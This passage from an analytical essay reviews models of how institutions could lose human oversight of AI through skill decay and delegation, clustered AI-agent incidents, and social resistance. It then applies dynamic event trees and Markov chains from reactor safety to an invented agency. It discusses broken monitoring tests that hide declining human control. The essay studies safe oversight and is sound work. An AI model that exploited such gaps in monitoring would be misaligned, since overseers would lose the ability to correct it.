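Better AI lowers the boundary curve, so more people start on the side where they lose their skill. A person who starts at skill 0.6 and delegation 0.4 recovers when the AI's skill is 0.5 but loses all their skill when it is 0.7. Huang and Vishnoi show that for any starting point with some skill and some delegation, there is a level of AI skill that puts that point exactly on the boundary. An agency that set its alarm level for last year's system might therefore have passed the point of no return even if its staff have not changed.

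The quality of the work gives little warning. A person less skilled than the AI can do better work with it at first, but eventually does worse than if they had practised alone. Better AI tends to delay this crossover. The crossover depends on the optimistic assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect. If human skill levelled off below the AI's, permanent delegation would produce better work, and the objection to it would have to be about control rather than performance.

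The model still produces the two outcomes after several changes, such as letting the AI's quality vary between tasks or letting people misjudge how good it is. If people also learn by studying the AI's output, the bad outcome becomes low skill rather than no skill. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit any version of the model to real people, and their time scale has no unit.

In the model, a manager could also intervene by adding a penalty of 0.11 to each delegated task, measured on the same scale as the errors. An AI with skill 0.5 would then attract only as much delegation as one with skill 0.4 does without the penalty, because $0.25 + 0.11 = 0.6^2$. This is enough to prevent the loss of control in the first case in the table.

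### The enrichment paradox and its evidence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a similar model and tried to tie it to data. They named it after a result in ecology, in which a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. Their variables are human capability $H$ and delegation $D$, and $K$ is the capability of the AI:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

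$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}$$

Human capability again grows with practice and fades with delegation. The small constant $\varepsilon$ lets people relearn a skill they have almost entirely lost. The last term represents social pressure, which makes people delegate more when average delegation, $\bar{D}$, is higher. This model also has a skilled outcome and a dependent one, with a saddle point between them, as long as the AI is not perfectly capable.

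Park and colleagues calculated the forgetting rate $\beta$ from studies in four fields. They took one reported loss and one duration $t$ from each and applied $\beta = -\ln(1-\text{loss})/t$.

| Field | Reported result | Duration | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Students with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% below others on unaided exams | four 90-minute sessions | 0.047 per session |
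| Endoscopy | Doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths fell by 21% once the AI was gone | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation | Correlation of −0.68 between satellite navigation use and spatial memory, read as a 30% loss | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Aviation | 38% of airline pilots failed basic awareness tasks in simulators | about 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Park and colleagues fit one parameter to one number from each study, so the model matches each study perfectly whatever the study found. They acknowledge this. They give the number of participants only for the endoscopy study, which had 19 experienced doctors.

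The endoscopy study comes closest to measuring a loss of skill. The students may have learned less than the others without forgetting anything. The 30 per cent for navigation is a guess, because it is based on a correlation, which doesn't establish how much skill anyone lost. For aviation, the paper treats the share of pilots who failed as if every pilot had lost that share of their ability, and spreads the loss over a whole career.

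The rates are also hard to extrapolate over longer periods. At 0.02 a week, endoscopists who kept using the AI would lose about two thirds of their capability in a year, which a follow-up study could check. More importantly, each study gives only one measure of loss, so we cannot use these figures to distinguish a model with two outcomes from one with steady decay.

Park and colleagues also fitted the capability equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the equation accounts for 95 per cent of the variation across 102 scores. But they replaced delegation with data on internet use, which the model does not predict, so the fit left out the feedback that creates two outcomes. Internet use is also a rough proxy for delegation to AI.

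In a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, Park and colleagues found that human capability collapses once AI capability passes a threshold of about 0.85. People's average capability ended above 0.80 when the AI was below 0.80, at 0.59 when the AI was at 0.85, and at 0.16 when it was at 0.90. The simulated people started with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was better than most of them from the first step. The threshold may therefore reflect people's starting capability as much as any property of AI. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

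Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible also needs qualifying. The supplement gives about 2,000 steps as the time to climb from zero capability to 0.5 with the AI removed. Solving the equation with the stated values ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$) gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. With their baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, full delegation takes about 92 steps to reduce capability from 0.8 to 0.05, and practice without AI restores it in about 82. People in this model are trapped because the AI stays available and attractive. Whether an institution can stop delegating therefore matters more than whether its staff could relearn the work.

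### Incidents that trigger incidents

Both models move smoothly, but real systems also suffer shocks. A more general law of motion for a state variable $x$ has three parts:

$$dx_t = f(x_t)\,dt + \sigma(x_t)\,dW_t + J\,dN_t$$

Here $f$ is the drift, the second term adds small continuous random movements, and $N_t$ counts sudden incidents, each of which moves $x$ by an amount $J$. Huang and Vishnoi tested the second term by adding noise to the delegation equation. The boundary between the basins barely moved, but near it the outcome depended on chance.

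Many models assume that incidents arrive independently. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, argue that those of AI agents come in clusters, because an agent that misreads a file goes on to act on its mistake. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident raises the rate of later ones for a while:

$$\lambda_t^i = \mu^i + \sum_j \int_{(0,t)} \phi_{ij}(t-s)\, dN_s^j$$

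Incidents are either false beliefs about the project or invalid actions, and each type can trigger the other. The rate $\lambda_t^i$ of incidents of type $i$ is a baseline $\mu^i$ plus a contribution from every past incident. Each contribution fades over time according to $\phi_{ij}$.

The total number of incidents depends heavily on how many further incidents each one triggers. If the average is 0.8, one initial incident leads to $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ in all. If human checking halves the average to 0.4, the total falls to about 1.7. Yan and colleagues assume that checking weakens cascades in this way, based loosely on experiments in which outside feedback helped AI systems repair code.

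There is some evidence that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues fitted models to records of coding agents and tested them on 78 further sessions containing 52 incidents. On average, the model that took earlier incidents into account gave each incident a probability about a fifth higher than one that ignored them. A second data set of 950 agent runs also supported clustering. The researchers describe both analyses as exploratory and their incident labels as provisional. A hard task could also produce a run of errors without one causing the next.

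Clustered shocks matter for the point of no return because they leave a system less time to recover than the same number of incidents spread over years. It is less clear whether shocks push a system toward that point or away from it. A visible failure might make people trust the AI less and practise more. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised final human capability from 0.13 to 0.35. An unnoticed error gives people no reason to delegate less.

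In simulations by Yan and colleagues, a supervisor who starts with the AI in charge has control for 0.9 per cent of the time when cascades are at half their baseline strength, and for 74 per cent when they are at one and a half times that strength. But when the fixed cost of human work rises from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline, the share of time under human control falls from 76 to 14 per cent. The supervisor in the model sees every incident promptly and never loses skill. A supervisor whose skill faded, as in the other two models, would notice fewer incidents and might conclude that the AI had become safer.

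### From one person to an institution

None of these three papers measures an organisation losing control. Huang and Vishnoi describe one learner, and Yan and colleagues describe one project under one supervisor. Park and colleagues come closest, with a simulated population and national test scores, but both measure average individual ability.

An average person can be a poor model of a group. Suppose half of an office has skill 0.8 and delegates 5 per cent of its work, while the other half has skill 0.2 and delegates 70 per cent. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with an AI skill of 0.5, the first half eventually reaches full skill and the second half loses all of its skill. The average employee, with skill 0.5 and delegation of 37.5 per cent, lies just above the saddle, so modelling only that employee predicts that skill collapses across the whole office. Averaging also increased the predicted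 loss in Park and colleagues' work, where it was 46 to 152 per cent greater in the averaged equations than in the simulation of separate people.

If half the employees in an office keep their full skill, that may be enough when they review the difficult cases, but useless when managers assign reviews at random. Institutions can also hire skilled replacements, at least while other employers still train them. Park and colleagues instead assume that newcomers have the average capability of the existing population, which speeds up the decline. Fixing newcomers' capability at 0.5 slowed the decline in their simulation but didn't prevent it.

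The larger difference is that institutions can make rules. An individual may delegate more or less depending on results, but an agency can require staff to decide a fifth of all cases unaided. American aviation regulators already recommend more manual flying for a similar reason. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, fixed delegation leads to only one outcome, so a rule that was consistently followed would remove the point of no return. That outcome could still be poor. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, requiring 20 per cent unaided work at an AI capability of 0.9 nearly doubled final human capability, but only from 0.16 to 0.31.

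An agency whose budget depends on clearing cases may relax the requirement as the AI improves, and delegation then rises with the AI's performance again. Whether the two-outcome model applies to an institution therefore depends mainly on who sets the level of delegation and what could make them change it.

### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to gradual scenarios, especially those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they treat technology as the driver of history and society as passive, and that they describe feedback at length but only the kind that makes matters worse.

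He argues that people's response to a technology depends as much on what they believe about it as on its measured effects. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Beliefs about a technology, including AI, can also lead to organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He expects conflict rather than a smooth loss of human control, because some people will come to depend on the AI industry and defend it, while others will lose work or autonomy and organise against it.

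Countries would then follow different paths because their institutions differ. Jedlička thinks that the European Union may absorb the shock better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly, and that China's government can control both the technology and the public story about it. Early choices can also lock a country in, as Britain's choice of railway gauge did. AI companions could have opposite effects on different users, since some would bond with them and others would resent being steered.

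He concludes that the future branches and can reverse or jump. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI. Such a break could redirect or stop the technology before it arrives, so if many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, their reaction might keep it from coming true.

The criticism applies to the equations above, because in Huang and Vishnoi's basic model people delegate less only when the AI performs worse than they do, and nobody objects on principle. The model's delegation cost can stand in for public resistance. With an AI skill of 0.5, the low-skill outcome disappears only if that cost exceeds $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, the whole difference in error between the AI and a person with no skill. With an AI skill of 0.9, the cost must exceed 0.99. Weaker resistance moves the curve and prevents the low-skill outcome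 in some cases, but doesn't eliminate it.

Defenders of the gradual view can accept that people will resist but doubt that they will do so strongly or early enough. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that AI removes this need. Resistance may achieve little once people have lost that leverage. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

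Several of his mechanisms also support the opposing argument, because lock-in, attachment to AI companions and a political bloc that depends on the industry would all speed up a loss of control. The claim that gradual scenarios include only reinforcing feedback is too strong for Kasirzadeh's scenario, which includes partial recoveries.

Jedlička's case against a single smooth path is nevertheless persuasive. A law of motion based on drift may describe the years between upheavals reasonably well but miss the upheavals that decide the outcome, and its parameters may differ from one country to the next. An analyst could easily add a branch for a revolt or a ban but would find it hard to give that branch a probability, because Jedlička doesn't specify when each mechanism becomes decisive and regards major social upheavals as notoriously hard to foresee, even for the people taking part in them.

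## Building a dynamic event tree

The laws of motion in the previous section describe smooth change, but an institution also faces events with uncertain outcomes. For example, a review may find a problem or miss it, and a court may block a new system or allow it. A dynamic event tree models both. A program moves the state variable along its drift, and when the modelled system meets a stated condition, the program splits the history into branches and follows each one.

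To build a dynamic event tree, analysts write only the rules and then calculate the order and timing of events from them. For a fixed tree, such as the one for the broken pipe, they decide in advance which events occur and in what order.

### The algorithm

*Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis* (Acosta and Siu, 1993) defines a dynamic event tree by five choices. The analyst chooses which variables can split, which other variables affect the branch probabilities, when splitting happens, when a branch ends or drops out, and which tools calculate the drift and the probabilities. In the agency example, only the result of a review can split, and the branch probabilities depend on $h$, the share of cases in which staff can overturn the AI. Splitting happens when $h$ reaches 0.60 or 0.40, and a branch ends when $h$ reaches 0.20 or time runs out.

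The program then works through these steps:

1. Set the starting state. The clock stands at zero, $h$ is 0.80, and there is one branch with probability 1.
2. Advance the clock by one step, $\Delta t$.
3. Apply the drift, so that $h$ falls by $0.10\,\Delta t$ in every live branch.
4. Test the branching rules. Has $h$ reached 0.60 or 0.40?
5. Split any branch that meets a rule into one copy per outcome. In the copy where the review succeeds, $h$ goes back to 0.80. In the other it stays where it is.
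6. Multiply each copy's probability by the chance of its outcome.
7. Prune the branches whose probability has fallen below a cutoff, and keep a running total of what they held.
8. Stop the branches that have reached 0.20 or the last year, and return to step 2 with the rest.
9. Sum the probabilities of all the paths that ended in loss.

In symbols, the chance of losing control by time $T$ is

$$P(\text{loss by } T) = \sum_{\text{paths lost by } T}\; \prod_k p_k(h_k)$$

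where $h_k$ is the level of control at the $k$-th branching on a path and $p_k$ is the chance of the outcome that the path took there. The fixed tree uses the same sum of products. Here, though, each probability depends on the state of the system when the branching happens, which depends on the drift and on everything earlier in the path.

With time steps of 0.75 years, $h$ is 0.65 after two steps and 0.575 after three, so the review due at 0.60 happens late and with slightly worse odds. A program can avoid this delay by calculating exactly when $h$ crosses the setpoint. Acosta and Siu accepted the error and treated anything that happened during a step as if it happened at its end.

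### Twelve paths in ten years

In the agency example, all reviews fall in even years, so a two-year step is exact. The table lists every path over ten years. Each entry gives the level of $h$ at the review and the result.

| Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | By year 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 fails | 0.40 fails | – | – | lost in year 6 | 0.2400 |
| 0.60 works | 0.60 fails | 0.40 fails | – | lost in year 8 | 0.1440 |
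| 0.60 works | 0.60 works | 0.60 fails | 0.40 fails | lost in year 10 | 0.0864 |
| 0.60 fails | 0.40 works | 0.60 fails | 0.40 fails | lost in year 10 | 0.0384 |
| 0.60 works | 0.60 works | 0.60 works | 0.60 works | $h$ = 0.60 | 0.1296 |
| 0.60 works | 0.60 works | 0.60 fails | 0.40 works | $h$ = 0.60 | 0.0576 |
| 0.60 works | 0.60 fails | 0.40 works | 0.60 works | $h$ = 0.60 | 0.0576 |
| 0.60 fails | 0.40 works | 0.60 works | 0.60 works | $h$ = 0.60 | 0.0576 |
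| 0.60 fails | 0.40 works | 0.60 fails | 0.40 works | $h$ = 0.60 | 0.0256 |
| 0.60 works | 0.60 works | 0.60 works | 0.60 fails | $h$ = 0.40 | 0.0864 |
| 0.60 works | 0.60 fails | 0.40 works | 0.60 fails | $h$ = 0.40 | 0.0384 |
| 0.60 fails | 0.40 works | 0.60 works | 0.60 fails | $h$ = 0.40 | 0.0384 |

On the first path, the agency never recovers. Its first review fails with probability 0.4 and its second with probability 0.6, so it loses control in year 6 with probability $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. If the first review works, the agency starts again from 0.80 in year 2, so it can lose control in year 8 at the earliest, with probability $0.6 \times 0.24 = 0.144$. Two paths end in loss in year 10. Adding up the paths gives a probability of loss of 0.24 by year 6, 0.384 by year 8 and 0.509 by year 10.

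Nearly half of the agencies that lose control within ten years have never had a successful review. At the others, a manager looking at the records in the year after a successful review would have thought the problem was solved.

Over 20 years the probability of loss rises to 0.84, and given enough time it approaches 1. Every successful review puts the agency back at 0.80 with the same 24 per cent chance of an uninterrupted fall, so agencies lose control after about 13.7 years on average. The probability approaches 1 because the example assumes that nobody learns from a successful review. An agency that halved the drift after its first scare would last much longer.

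### Where to branch

DYLAM, the dynamic logical analytical methodology, dates from the 1980s and was the first method for building dynamic event trees. Its basic form branches at fixed time intervals, when each component may fail or keep working. A later version branches only when the probability that a system is still in its old state has dropped to a threshold set by the user.

Branching at fixed intervals suits events that no threshold triggers. The agency's best reviewer can resign in any month, whatever the value of $h$, and a tree that branches every month will include that possibility. The analyst also doesn't need to know beforehand which levels of $h$ matter. The drawback is a very large number of branches, most of which differ only in whether something happened in March or April.

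Spain's nuclear regulator developed Integrated Safety Assessment (ISA), which branches only when a variable crosses a setpoint or when someone has to act. The agency example follows this pattern. The tree stays small, and each branching corresponds to an action a person or machine has to take. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* also argues for branching on the state of a simulated system, because branches then appear only when they are physically appropriate and the order of events depends less on the analyst's opinion.

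ISA assumes that equipment fails mainly when it is called on to operate. That is reasonable for a standby pump but doubtful for an institution, where control may gradually be lost between reviews or in an office that has no reviews. A tree that branches only at alarms can't represent a loss of control where no alarm was installed.

ISA also accounts for uncertain timing. Parhizkar (2022), in *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explains that the analyst treats each sequence as a group of possible histories, runs enough of them to find which ones end in failure, and then calculates how often such failures would occur. Queral, Ibáñez and colleagues applied this to possible accidents at the Zion nuclear plant in which a cooling system for the plant's components is lost. For each sequence in the tree, they mapped the "damage domain", the combinations of operator action times that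 would let the fuel overheat.

The agency has a damage domain too. Suppose that managers take $a$ years to notice the decline and then $b$ years to repair it, while $h$ keeps falling. They lose control whenever $a + b$ exceeds six years. If each delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to five years, the damage domain covers 32 per cent of the possible combinations. Someone who rejects those odds can still use the map to see that a three-year repair is safe only if managers notice the decline within three years.

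Some uncertain quantities, such as the speed of decline, have neither a threshold nor a short list of possible values. *MCDET*, a method from the German reactor safety organisation GRS, draws such quantities at random and uses the tree for events with a few distinct outcomes. Each set of draws produces a new tree. Suppose three draws for the agency's yearly decline are 0.07, 0.10 and 0.15. The three trees have the same shape but run at different speeds, and the probability of loss by year 10 is 0.24, 0.51 and 0.69 respectively.

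The analyst should report the average, 0.48, if the speed varies by chance from agency to agency, and the whole range if one unknown speed applies to all of them. MCDET can handle both kinds of uncertainty, but the analyst has to decide which kind applies to the speed.

*A Benchmark of Dynamic Reliability Methods for Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Pan, Di Maio and Zio, 2017) compared the computing time of these approaches on a tank with two pumps and a valve. It tested a dynamic event tree that could branch at regular time steps, MCDET, and plain Monte Carlo simulation, which generates one random history at a time. For 30 simulated hours, the tree took about four and a half hours, MCDET took two and a half days for 100,000 trees, and Monte Carlo took more than a week for 300,000 histories. The tree had less to compute because it used time steps of 0.66 hours, while the other two used steps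 of 0.1 hours.

The ranking changed with the length of the simulated period. The tree's computing time grew exponentially with that length, while that of the other two methods grew roughly in proportion to it, so Pan and colleagues recommend the tree only for short periods. MCDET also found rare accidents much faster than Monte Carlo, with one case of the tank running dry every half hour of computing, compared with one every five hours. For a loss of control that takes decades, these results favour sampling or a tree that branches rarely.

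### Cutting a continuous quantity into branches

A response time can take any value, but a tree without random sampling has to represent it by a few branches. *Uncertainty Propagation in Dynamic Event Trees* (Karanki, Dang and MacMillan, 2014) measured the resulting error on a problem with a known answer. A false signal opens a valve, and a tank filled to 10 metres starts to drain. An operator has to close the valve before the water falls to 2 metres, which takes about 25 minutes. A typical operator needs six minutes, and only about four in 10,000 are too slow. Including the chance that the valve jams, the exact probability of failure is 0.000598.

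| Branches for the response time | Estimated probability of failure | Ratio to the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0502 | 84 |
| 7 | 0.00119 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.000783 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 0.000643 | 1.07 |

The four-branch tree has a quick operator, a typical one, a slow one and one who never acts. The last branch has a probability of 5 per cent, more than a hundred times the real chance that the operator acts too late. The better trees put their extra branches in the slowest tenth of response times, where the outcome changes.

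The position of the cuts matters as much as their number. With five branches, the estimate was between 2 and 84 times too high, depending on where the analysts put the last cut. Each branch stands for a whole range of operators but uses the response time of the slowest. With the last cut at the slowest one in 10,000 operators, nearly 5 per cent of operators were assigned a response time too long to save the tank.

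The paper recommends adding branches in stages and stopping when the estimate barely changes. All the errors there were in the cautious direction because the tree used the slowest time in each range. A tree that used the middle of each range could err in either direction.

In *A comparison of dynamic event tree methods*, Karanki, Dang and colleagues (2018) compared cutting with sampling on a harder problem, a chemical reactor that processes one batch at a time. Whether an upset becomes an accident depends on the ingredient concentrations, the coolant flow and the timing of two operator actions, all of which vary continuously. The team tested four versions of the dynamic event tree, giving each practically the same number of sequences to calculate. They checked the results against a much longer Monte Carlo calculation from Podofillini and Dang's *Conventional and dynamic safety analysis* (2012).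 The trees matched it fairly well with far less computation.

*A comparison of dynamic event tree methods* then adds uncertainty about the model's parameters and compares two of the methods, one that discretizes continuous quantities and one that samples them. It explains that this part has no reference result because the Monte Carlo calculation would take an enormous number of runs to converge. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with a reference would be. The comparison also measures only numerical accuracy, since every method used the same equations for the reactor. In a model of human control over AI, error in the equations is likely to be much larger than error in the tree.

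### When the grid changes the answer

Adding branches improved the tank estimate because the operator still responded only once, and the tree described that response in more detail. Extra branches make an estimate worse when each one gives the system another chance to recover.

In the agency example, the reviews at 0.60 and 0.40 are events that the agency really holds. Suppose instead that the analyst uses them as a stand-in for a correction that could come at any time. To be more precise, the analyst places branchings at 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and keeps the rule that each succeeds with probability $h$. The chance that all of them fail is now

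$$0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.025$$

Changing only the grid has reduced the chance of an uninterrupted fall from 0.24 to 0.025. With a branching at every 0.05, it would be 0.00027, or about one in 3,800. Further refinement drives it towards zero, so anyone who followed the advice to add branches until the estimate settles would at least notice the mistake.

The error is to attach a fixed probability to each grid line. The remedy is a rate per year, from which the program calculates a probability for the time that each step covers. If the agency holds about one review every two years and each succeeds with probability $h$, corrections arrive at a rate of $0.5h$ a year. The chance of a correction during a step from $t_1$ to $t_2$ is then

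$$p = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{t_1}^{t_2} 0.5\,h(t)\,dt\right)$$

The chance of correction now grows with the length of the step. Over the six-year fall, $h$ averages 0.5, so the integral is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 6 = 1.5$. The chance of no correction is $\exp(-1.5)$, or 0.22. With three steps of two years, the chances of no correction are 0.497, 0.607 and 0.741, and their product is again 0.22. Any other spacing of the steps gives the same result.

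A smaller discretisation error remains in the timing of recoveries. If the program lets every corrected agency start again at the end of the step, the probability of loss by year 10 is 0.44 with two-year steps, 0.47 with one-year steps and 0.50 with half-year steps. It rises towards about 0.52 as the steps get shorter, because agencies recover sooner and so can start their next decline sooner. In the limit the tree becomes a continuous event tree, in which a branch can begin at any moment. *Probabilistic dynamics* (1994) compares the theory of continuous event trees with DYLAM on a simple problem.

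Sometimes an agency does hold five reviews, and then the figure of 0.025 may be correct, provided the reviews fail independently. If the same managers miss the same problem each time for the same reason, the third review adds little to the first two.

### Too many paths

A tree with one yes-or-no review every year for 20 years has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, paths. The agency example has only 143 over the same period, because its reviews are less frequent and paths stop branching once an agency is lost. A realistic model with a dozen uncertain events would soon have too many paths for any computer to handle without some way of limiting the tree.

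Analysts usually keep the tree manageable by pruning paths whose probability falls below a cutoff. Acosta and Siu set cutoffs between one in a million and one in 10,000 for their runs with human error. Paths that are negligible individually may not be negligible together. If each yearly review is equally likely to succeed or fail, the tree has about a million paths after 20 years, each with a probability just below one in a million. A cutoff of one in a million would therefore delete all of them in year 20.

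The agency tree loses less probability, but still a good deal. With a cutoff of 0.01 over 20 years, the program keeps 14 of the 143 paths and calculates the probability of loss as 0.71 instead of 0.84. The dropped branches held 0.28 of the probability. Because the program kept a running total of what it dropped, the analyst can state that the true value lies between 0.71 and 0.99. Without that total, the analyst could mistake 0.71 for the full probability of loss. Parhizkar lists underestimation from cutoffs as a limitation of DYLAM.

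Pruning also biases the tree against the slow, interrupted loss of control that Kasirzadeh drew as a zigzag. Each branching lowers a path's probability, and a long decline with several partial recoveries involves more branchings than a sudden collapse, so its path is more likely to be pruned.

Merging introduces no error in this example. In the table, five different paths leave the agency at $h$ = 0.80 just after the review in year 8, and their possible futures are identical from then on, so the program can replace them with one branch of probability 0.328. If it merges before it prunes, it never has more than three live branches, and a cutoff of 0.01 removes none of them in 20 years.

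Merging branches is safe only when they have the same future. The overloaded office and the office that lost its experts have different futures, even when both are at 0.40.

### A tree that includes what the crew believes

Acosta and Siu built their tree to preserve this kind of difference. They studied the rupture of a tube in a steam generator, where hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. A broken tube can let radioactivity bypass the containment building and escape into the air. The crew has to recognise the accident, isolate the damaged generator and lower the reactor's pressure until the leak stops.

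Acosta and Siu's model describes the crew by its diagnosis, its plan and its quality, which includes stress and teamwork. The crew may believe that the plant is running normally, that something undefined is wrong, that a tube has ruptured, or that a small pipe has broken, which looks similar. The plan is one of four emergency procedures and a position among their 84 steps. The crew can skip a step or get stuck on one. They held quality constant in this study.

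Every 30 seconds of simulated time, the program calculated the pressures and water levels and stopped any branch that had reached an end state. It then branched on the equipment, the diagnosis and the plan. Finally, it dropped unlikely branches and merged any remaining branches in which the equipment and crew were in the same state and the reactor's pressure and temperature nearly matched.

Acosta and Siu estimated the crew's probabilities by judgment. They studied the procedures, consulted a training instructor and an expert on human error, and rated the likelihood of each change on a nine-point scale, on which "very unlikely" meant 0.10 and "likely" meant 0.70. They made a crew unlikely to abandon its first diagnosis, since people tend to stick with their first diagnosis.

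The plant could in principle be in about 96 million states, but the tree for an accident without emergency feedwater, which supplies the steam generators, had 52 scenarios, and the whole problem needed roughly 200. Most of the reduction came from the cutoffs and from assumptions, such as that crews largely follow procedures. The complete tree still did not fit in the memory of a 1990s personal computer, so the analysts ran it in parts.

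| Equipment already out of service | Crew cools and depressurises the reactor successfully |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Radiation alarm | 91% |
| Emergency feedwater | 89% |
| Emergency feedwater and radiation alarm | 72% |

The alarm plays no direct part in cooling the reactor, but when it fails, the crew takes longer to recognise the accident. With both the feedwater and the alarm out of service, the crew also switched off the emergency injection of water in about 10 per cent of cases. Some of those crews still cooled the reactor, so the 72 per cent doesn't include every good outcome. Neither of the two plant assessments that Acosta and Siu used for comparison modelled the alarm, so neither could link these failures to it.

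The percentages are not very reliable as forecasts, because the crew probabilities are opinions and the simple model of the plant drifts away from a more detailed simulator later in the accident. Acosta and Siu also assume that crews are more careful when the alarm is broken, which they call arguable because the crew may not know that it is broken. They acknowledge that their method has no theory of why operators act as they do. Their structural result, that two scenarios with identical equipment could end differently, is more convincing because it assumes only that a crew without an alarm is slower to understand what is happening. They also point out that merging branches on equipment alone would reduce the tree to something much like a conventional one.

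An agency's alarm can also be broken. The agency measures $h$ by planting wrong decisions among the real ones, and staff may learn to spot the planted cases. The measured share would then stay high while the real share fell, and no review would start. Suppose this happens at 30 per cent of agencies. Those agencies all lose control in year 6, so the overall probability of loss is $0.7 \times 0.24 + 0.3 = 0.47$ by then and 0.66 by year 10.

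An analyst who tracked only $h$ might average the effect of broken tests into each review's chance of success, making it 0.42 when $h$ is 0.60 and 0.28 when $h$ is 0.40. The resulting tree gives a probability of 0.42 by year 6, which is too low, and 0.73 by year 10, which is too high, because it treats missed corrections as independent. In the model with two kinds of agency, a missed correction at 0.60 raises the chance that the test is broken from 30 to 52 per cent, and an agency with a broken test will also miss the next correction.

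## Using Markov and semi-Markov models

A Markov model takes the merging of branches a step further. The analyst lists the states a system can be in and, for each state, the chance of moving to every other state in one step. The program then tracks the probability of each state without having to store paths.

A continuous quantity such as $h$ has infinitely many values, so the analyst first divides its range into intervals, called cells, and treats each cell as one state.

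### The transition matrix

In the agency example every review falls in an even year, so four states are enough: $h$ = 0.80, 0.60 or 0.40 just after a review, and loss of control. The transition matrix holds the chance of each move in one two-year step:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for the present state and the columns for the next one, both in the order 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, lost. In the first row, for example, an agency at 0.80 has a 0.6 chance of being back at 0.80 two years later and a 0.4 chance of being at 0.60. Each row adds up to 1. In the last row, a lost agency stays lost, which makes "lost" an absorbing state.

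If the row vector $p_n$ holds the probabilities of the four states after $n$ steps, the next step is one multiplication:

$$p_{n+1} = p_n P$$

After one step, the first two states have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of being at 0.80 after the second step is then $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. Five multiplications, one per step, cover ten years.

| Year | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Lost |
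|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.408 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| 8 | 0.328 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.384 |
| 10 | 0.262 | 0.131 | 0.098 | 0.509 |

The last column matches the tree, and multiplying by the matrix ten times gives the same 0.84 for year 20. This took 143 paths in the tree, while the matrix still has four states.

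The drawback of this saving is that the table no longer shows how an agency reached its state. To find out how many of the lost agencies had never had a successful review, the analyst would need separate states for agencies with and without a past success.

The matrix also shows a long-run pattern that is hard to see in a list of paths. The surviving agencies settle into fixed proportions, with about 53 per cent at 0.80, 27 per cent at 0.60 and 20 per cent at 0.40. Those at 0.40 all lose control within two years, so one survivor in five loses control every two years. The risk differs greatly between agencies, since one that has just returned to 0.80 is safe for six years.

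### Average time to loss

The matrix gives the average time to loss without any simulation. Let $T_{80}$, $T_{60}$ and $T_{40}$ be the average number of years left from each state. Every step takes two years, after which the agency has the average time left from its new state:

$$T_{40} = 2, \qquad T_{60} = 2 + 0.4\,T_{80} + 0.6\,T_{40}, \qquad T_{80} = 2 + 0.6\,T_{80} + 0.4\,T_{60}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $T_{60} = 3.2 + 0.4\,T_{80}$. Substituting this into the third gives $0.24\,T_{80} = 3.28$, so $T_{80}$ is 13.7 years and $T_{60}$ is 8.7 years. The outcome of a review at 0.60 therefore makes an average difference of five years to the agency.

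### What a state has to include

These models rest on the Markov assumption, which hydrologists also have to meet when they model dams. Segovia-García (2026) models reservoir storage as a Markov chain in two ways. The first, following Moran, treats inflows as independent from one period to the next, so the storage level alone is a sufficient state. The second, following Lloyd, treats inflows as correlated and forming their own Markov chain, so two equally full reservoirs can differ in how their storage is likely to change if one has just had a wet season and the other a dry one.

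The model needs the same repair for agencies with broken tests. The analyst can split each of the states at 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 into two, one for working tests and one for broken tests. An agency with broken tests then always moves to the next lower state. If 30 per cent of agencies start with broken tests, the matrix reproduces the tree's figures for years 6 and 10. This repair works only for hidden differences that the analyst has thought of.

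### Filling the matrix from a simulation

The agency's matrix came directly from its invented rules. For a physical system, engineers usually have equations or a simulator instead. The cell-to-cell mapping technique turns these into transition probabilities by starting the simulator from several points in each cell and counting how many runs end in each cell one step later.

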